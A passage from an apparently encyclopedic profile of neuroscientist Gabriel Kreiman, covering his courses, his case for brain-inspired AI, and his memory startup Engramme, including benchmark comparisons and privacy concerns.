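Students heard about possible projects on the second and third evenings, worked on them with help from faculty and teaching assistants, and presented the results on the last two full days. The schedule also included a weekend workshop on the theory of learning, a day on AI for robots and other physical agents, an ethics discussion, and a contest in which teams built boats and raced them off a nearby beach. Former students came back for an alumni day. Its speakers included Carlos Ponce and William Lotter, who had both worked with Kreiman at Harvard.

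Kreiman and Poggio directed the course in 2018, when Boris Katz and Matt Wilson were listed as invited faculty. Katz is an MIT computer scientist who works on language. Wilson is an MIT neuroscientist who studies memory in the hippocampus and was one of CBMM's original principal investigators. By 2026, both had joined Kreiman and Poggio as directors. In February of that year, Kreiman invited applications for a session from 7 to 28 August (Kreiman, 2026, *Brains, Minds and Machines Summer Course 2026*), so he had kept this role after leaving Harvard. He signed the announcement as chief executive of Engramme and, confusingly, still as a professor at Harvard Medical School.

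### Two Harvard courses

Undergraduates could take Kreiman's course on Visual Object Recognition as Neuro 130, and graduate students could take it as Neuro 230. In autumn 2023 he gave 11 of its 12 lectures, according to Harvard's *Class Notes, Slides, Videos* (2023). After an introduction and a lecture on what seeing is like, he turned to the retina and the statistics of natural images. These two subjects are related because neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the retina can encode the scene efficiently by mainly signalling where the brightness changes.

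The next lecture was about lesions. Damage to one part of the brain can leave a person able to see but unable to recognise faces, for example, which is evidence of what that part does. Kreiman then covered the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and the later visual areas, up to the border between vision and cognition. The course turned to computers only in the eighth week, with three lectures on models of vision and on teaching machines to see. A colleague lectured on how vision connects with the rest of cognition, and Kreiman finished with visual consciousness, which he had studied at Caltech with flash suppression.

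His textbook *Biological and Computer Vision* (2021) covers much of the same material as the lectures in a similar order. Some chapters share titles with lectures, including "Teaching Computers How to See", and both end with visual consciousness. The book discusses lesions together with electrical stimulation of the brain, another way to find out what an area does by interfering with it.

Biological and Artificial Intelligence (Neuro 140/240) relied much more on guests. In spring 2025 Kreiman gave the first and last lectures, and other researchers gave the nine in between. They included Haim Sompolinsky on computational neuroscience, Tomer Ullman on psychology, Isaac Kohane on medicine and Cass Sunstein on law. Students had to be able to code but needed no background in neuroscience or machine learning. Teaching assistants ran four extra tutorials, the first on a program that recognises handwritten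 digits.

Each student worked alone on one semester-long project, which had to involve coding and be separate from any research the student was already doing in a laboratory. Harvard's *Welcome to Neuro 140/240!* (2025) suggests topics such as visual illusions, working memory, whether AI can understand humour, and the Turing test, which Kreiman's own group was working on. The final report counted for 50 per cent of the grade, a midterm report for 15 per cent, three smaller assignments for a combined 20 per cent, class participation for 10 per cent and the presentation for 5 per cent.

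Students could use ChatGPT and similar models if they cited them, handed in their prompts and explained exactly what they had done and when. They were responsible for any mistakes and could not blame the model. The final write-up had to be "exclusively the work of the student", with quotation marks around anything from another source. The rules seem to have allowed help with code or ideas, but not a report written by a chatbot.

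### What neuroscience offers AI

In *Brains, Minds and Machines Summer Course 2018* (Kreiman, 2018), an announcement to prospective students, Kreiman argued for studying brains and machines together. He called the basis of intelligence arguably the greatest problem in science and technology. He wrote that solving it would require understanding how intelligence emerges from computations in neural circuits, in enough detail to reproduce it in machines. AI systems of the time, such as IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri, worked only in narrow domains and depended on vast numbers of labelled examples. He expected that combining brain science, mathematics and engineering could produce much more robust algorithms.

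In *Deciphering brain codes to build smarter AI*, a lecture that the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines put online, he argued that experiments on people and other primates, together with computer models, can help explain how we recognise partly hidden objects and where we look when searching a scene. He listed using context, recognising actions and captioning images among the problems still to solve.

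The best historical support for his view comes from research on the visual cortex. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple cells" in cats that respond to an edge in one place, and "complex cells" that respond to the same edge across a range of places. They suggested that a complex cell combines the outputs of several simple cells.

A row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has an edge in the middle. Five simple cells each subtract the brightness of one pixel from that of its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A complex cell outputs the largest of these values, which is 1. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the simple cells give 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the complex cell still outputs 1. For a blank row, it outputs 0. The complex cell is therefore selective for the edge and invariant to its position.

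In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of these two kinds. Later convolutional networks, including AlexNet, kept the basic design. Poggio's model of the visual pathway, which Kreiman and his colleagues used in their 2005 paper, also takes the largest value in this way.

The strongest reply is that AI has owed little to neuroscience since then. Google engineers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Most of the later gains came from more data, more computing power and better engineering. Richard Sutton, whose textbook on reinforcement learning was on Kreiman's list of suggested books for Neuro 140/240, argued more generally in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that exploit growing computing power repeatedly beat methods that build in researchers' ideas about how minds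 work. Even convolution is optional, because transformers can match convolutional networks at vision with enough training data.

Kreiman's own texts do not reflect this. His February 2026 announcement repeats the 2018 argument almost word for word and still gives Watson and Siri as examples of "today's AI technologies". Language models now work across many domains, and they learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which needs no labels. They can also caption images and would have little trouble with Winston's drinking cat. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *Visual Object Recognition*, which describes his vision course, still states that humans outperform the best algorithms at visual recognition, which has not been true in general for years.

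Kreiman has also tried to apply ideas from the brain to machine learning. Artificial neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, in which an error signal travels backwards from the output through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Real neurons have no known way to do exactly this. In 2022 Giorgia Dellaferrera and Kreiman proposed running the network forwards twice instead. The second time, the error from the first run alters the input, and each connection changes according to how the activity differed between the two runs. They tested the method on standard collections of small images. It is a plausible step towards explaining how a brain might learn, but developers of large AI models still use backpropagation.

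The last decade is therefore strong evidence against the claim that building intelligent machines requires an understanding of neural circuits. Understanding them could still help engineers build machines that learn more efficiently. A teenager has heard something like a hundred million words, whereas large language models train on trillions, and the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Much more efficient learning is clearly possible, and brains are the only working example of it. But engineers may reach that efficiency on their own before neuroscientists work out how the brain does it.

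AI's usefulness to neuroscience is a much stronger argument for collaboration. Kreiman and his colleagues needed a classifier to identify objects from neural activity in monkey cortex, and an image generator to find out which images "face cells" respond to most strongly.

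## Leaving Harvard to found Engramme

Kreiman had argued for years that ideas from the brain could improve AI, and in 2025 he left Harvard to try applying them in a business. Engramme, the company he runs, is developing software that shows people items from their emails, documents and calls when they become relevant, without their having to search. His co-founder, Spandan Madan, earned a doctorate in computer science at Harvard and spent seven years in Kreiman's laboratory. Kreiman credits him with much of the system's design and code.

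### From Memorious to Engramme

The founders first called the company Memorious. *Memorious*, a September 2025 article from Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, describes the help they got from the institute's Startup Foundry, a programme for researchers who want to start companies. Neither founder had much business training. They interviewed more than 50 potential users, including older people with memory loss, project managers and AI developers. By then they had a test version of an iPhone app and had raised $3 million in a round led by Mayfield Fund.

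Kreiman left Harvard that year, though the month is not public. He told the Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, that he could not augment human memory on a large scale from inside academia. Many of his colleagues thought the move was "crazy".

The company launched publicly as Engramme in March 2026. In April it opened a test version of an interface that lets other developers build the system into their apps, according to TestingCatalog's *Engramme opens memory API beta for app developers and teams* (2026). On 10 April, Bloomberg's *Harvard's Kreiman Seeks $100 Million To Build AI Memory Tech* reported that Engramme was in early talks to raise about $100 million. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources put the possible valuation at up to $1 billion. The company declined to comment. There is no public report that the round closed, and Engramme's list of news, which runs to June 2026, doesn't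 mention one. The $3 million is therefore the only confirmed funding.

A different company with almost the same name, Engram, did close a round of about that size. It raised $98 million at a $600 million valuation, according to Calcalist's *AI startup Engram raises $98 million at $600 million valuation*. Dan Biderman co-founded Engram out of Stanford, and it builds memory for businesses' AI models, partly to cut the cost of running them. Neuroscientists use the word "engram" for the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain.

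Sources give conflicting descriptions of Kreiman's academic post. Harvard IQSS called him a Harvard Medical School professor in September 2025, which he may still have been. He used the title himself when he announced the Woods Hole summer course in February 2026. Bloomberg called him a former professor on 10 April, but three days later The Independent's *AI startup to give humans ‘perfect’ memory launched by Harvard professor* (2026) described him as a current one. His old department is the best authority, and in November 2026 Harvard Medical School's ophthalmology pages listed him as "Former Professor of Ophthalmology" and "Former Faculty", although they still gave his academic rank as "Professor of Ophthalmology".

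### What the system is meant to do

Engramme calls its system a large memory model. As Kreiman and the company describe it, it works in four steps:

1. The user connects accounts such as email, photos, text messages and transcripts of Zoom calls, and the system takes in their contents.
2. It builds a personal index of this material. The company calls a person's whole collection of memories a "memorome", by analogy with the genome.
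3. It monitors what the user is doing, such as writing a document or talking to someone on Zoom. The company calls this current context the "ambience".
4. It picks out items that bear on the moment and shows them on a phone or smart glasses. Someone writing a paper might see an article they read three years ago, and someone calling an old friend might see what the two of them discussed last time.

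In the long term, Kreiman would like to put the technology inside the brain.

The company's position paper, *Memory is not search* (May 2026), estimates that a lifetime's memorome could reach one or two petabytes, or one to two million gigabytes. Nearly all of that is hypothetical video. Sixteen hours a day for 50 years is 292,000 hours, and compressed video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes an hour, which makes about 660,000 gigabytes. The paper puts an office worker's email at 30 to 50 million tokens a year, a token being roughly three-quarters of a word. Fifty years of that would take up only around 10 gigabytes. An ordinary search program could index it easily, but it is far too much for a language model to read at once.

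### Why Kreiman rejects language models

Kreiman and Madan started with language models but gave them up. "They are the wrong architecture for memory," Kreiman told the Harvard Independent, comparing their use to recalling memories with the language part of the brain. Brains do separate memory and language to some extent, since damage to the hippocampus can stop a person from forming new memories while leaving speech largely intact, but that doesn't mean a machine needs the same division.

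The position paper gives more specific reasons. A language model does not retain text from a conversation unless another system stores it. Current models can process about a million tokens at a time, a small fraction of one year's email, and they become less reliable as the input grows. Developers could instead train a model further on someone's records, but it may lose some of its general abilities or invent memories.

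The usual solution is search, in which a person or an AI agent writes a query and a program fetches the matching records. The paper's main objection is that writing a good query requires already remembering that there is something to find. A second objection is that search programs match words and shared meanings, while many human associations are personal. People often remember where they were when they heard shocking news, although the place has nothing to do with the news.

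Kreiman told the newspaper that Engramme uses algorithms of the kind neuroscientists use to model associative memory, which retrieves a stored item from part of it. In Engramme's *Everything you need to know about memory* (2025), a basketball game on television reminds someone that a customer called John has a son who plays soccer at university. A toy version might store three memories:

| Memory | Person | Place | Topic | Detail |
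|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | Café | Sport | His son plays soccer |
| 2 | John | Office | Prices | He wants a discount |
| 3 | Maria | Café | Holidays | She is going to Peru |

Suppose the user is on a call with John and the conversation turns to sport. The context then has two features, "John" and "sport". Each match earns one point, so memory 1 scores 2, memory 2 scores 1 and memory 3 scores 0. The system selects memory 1 and fills in the missing parts, the café and the son, without the user having to think of asking whether John has children. The Hopfield network that Kreiman's laboratory used for partly hidden objects completed patterns in a similar way, but with numbers instead of words.

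This example also shows how similar memory and search can be, since "John, sport" is a query that the software writes automatically. In 1996 Bradley Rhodes and Thad Starner built the Remembrance Agent, which continuously monitored what a person was typing and used ordinary text retrieval to display related notes and emails. The position paper cites their program as an early example of what Engramme wants to build, and it accepts that automatic search is a "feasible baseline deserving rigorous comparison". It predicts that such systems will struggle with vague cues, with information scattered over many documents and with knowing when to search. These predictions are reasonable, but the paper does not test them.

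The objection to the architecture of language models is weaker still. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention, the central operation in a transformer, is mathematically equivalent to retrieval in a modern form of Hopfield network. So transformers already perform a kind of associative recall on the text they are given. Kreiman's argument about scale is better, because nobody can fit a lifetime of records into a transformer's input.

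### Claims and evidence

Kreiman announced the launch on LinkedIn, promising "perfect and infinite memory" with "no searching, no prompting, no hallucinations" (quoted in Slashdot's *Neuroscientist's AI-Powered Startup Aims To Transform Human Cognition With Perfect, Infinite Memory*). No published paper, benchmark result or independent test of Engramme's system supports these claims.

The position paper does contain experiments, but they are on other systems. The company's researchers tested two simple approaches on existing memory benchmarks. In one, they gave a language model as much of a conversation history as it could take. In the other, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched the history as a text file. They then compared the results with scores that makers of specialised memory products had reported. Some of the scores, out of 1, were:

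| System | LongMemEval-S | BEAM, 1 million tokens | BEAM, 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reading the history | 0.81 | 0.64 | Too long to test |
| Claude Code searching a file | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Mem0 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The comparison is rough, because the products ran on different language models and sometimes answered different sets of questions. Engramme's researchers concluded that the benchmarks are too small to show whether specialised memory systems are any better, and they called for tests with at least 100 million tokens. Their criticism is fair, but by the same numbers, an unmodified agent with a text file is a strong competitor, and it is the kind of search system the researchers consider inadequate.

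The benchmarks also consist of explicit questions, whereas Engramme promises to bring things up unasked. *MemCog* (2026), from another group, describes a test of this ability in a conversational agent instructed to explore a linked store of memories on its own initiative. On the ProactiveMemBench benchmark, the agent's recall within the top five results was about 60 per cent, and human judges put its precision at 91 per cent. Without the instructions, recall fell to 45 per cent. Engramme could run a similar test on its own system.

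The position paper is also much more cautious than the company's marketing. Two months after the launch, it said lifelong AI memory still required new datasets, new benchmarks and "novel algorithms", and that models still needed the ability to handle 100 million tokens or more. Engramme may have unpublished methods that go further, but outsiders cannot judge them. Harvard IQSS credits discoveries in Kreiman's laboratory as the foundation for the technology. His work on event boundaries, for example, might help a system divide records into episodes, but the company has not explained how it uses any particular finding.

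"Perfect" memory would cover only what a device has recorded. In Engramme's *What do people need to remember?* (2026), 134 people noted down things they had once known and needed to look up during the day. After removing general-knowledge questions, the researchers had 1,940 questions left. The most common type concerned people's own past actions, usually in the last few hours or days. Some of the answers would be in an email or calendar, such as the time of a dentist's appointment, but others probably would not, such as where someone left the car keys or whether they had taken their vitamins. Continuous video might help with these, but it would also record everyone nearby.

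The study measured what people want from such a product and did not test whether Engramme provides it. It also left research on people with progressive memory loss to future work, although older adults had told the founders they were "desperate" for help. Kreiman describes the product as a memory aid and says it is not a cure for Alzheimer's disease. He expects people with early dementia to be among its first users.

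His theory of forgetting is open to question too. Engramme argues in its 2025 blog post that most forgotten information is still in the brain and that the right cue can bring it back. For instance, people who can't list every country in Latin America will still recognise Bolivia. But the volunteers in Kreiman's own 2018 experiment could barely recognise clips of their walks. Few cues could be better than a video of the event, so many of those details were probably gone or had never been stored. Engramme could still supply a record of them, which might be just as useful, but that would be different from reviving a dormant memory.

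A system that only displays original records cannot hallucinate their contents, but it can still show the wrong record, or an old address that the user takes for the current one. Kreiman has said that Engramme does not directly store raw data, only a processed and encrypted form. If the processing involves summarising, it can introduce mistakes. The position paper suggests keeping a separate store of evidence so that a system can check its memories. This is a sensible safeguard, but the company has not said whether its product has one.

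The launch post also stated that large memory models work in the same way as the brain, but a system that really did so would not be perfect. According to Kreiman, human memory compresses experience heavily and changes a little with every recall, so that "all memories are 'false' memories".

### Privacy and unequal access

Kreiman told the Harvard Independent that "there's nothing more intimate than your memories". He said that Engramme would not be able to read them and that users would have complete control over what they shared. These are the right promises, but he gave no technical details that would let anyone check them. Encryption protects stored data from people without the key, but software normally has to work on a user's records in readable form to match them to a live conversation. Whether Engramme could read the records depends largely on whether this happens on the user's own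 device or on a company's servers.

Storing only processed data also gives limited protection, because processing does not by itself make data anonymous. Search systems often convert text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92 per cent of short passages exactly from their embeddings alone, though Engramme may use a different format.

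User control is also incomplete, because emails and call transcripts contain other people's words. John may not want a customer's software to remember his son. The position paper calls for a "right to forget" and notes that this needs particular care when a model stores memories in its weights. Removing an email's influence from millions of weights is much harder than deleting the email from a folder.

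The newspaper also asked whether people who could afford perfect memory would have an advantage over those who could not. Kreiman replied that not everybody has access to language models, computers or cars either, and that the question "applies to almost anything". That is true, but it accepts that some people would have an advantage. It also falls short of the company's manifesto, in which Engramme (2026) committed itself to a world where "everyone has the power to remember everything". A stronger answer would have been that software can become cheap quickly, as free chatbots have shown. Even a free version would help some people much more than others, though, because it would have far more to retrieve for a lawyer who works through emails and documents than for a bricklayer.
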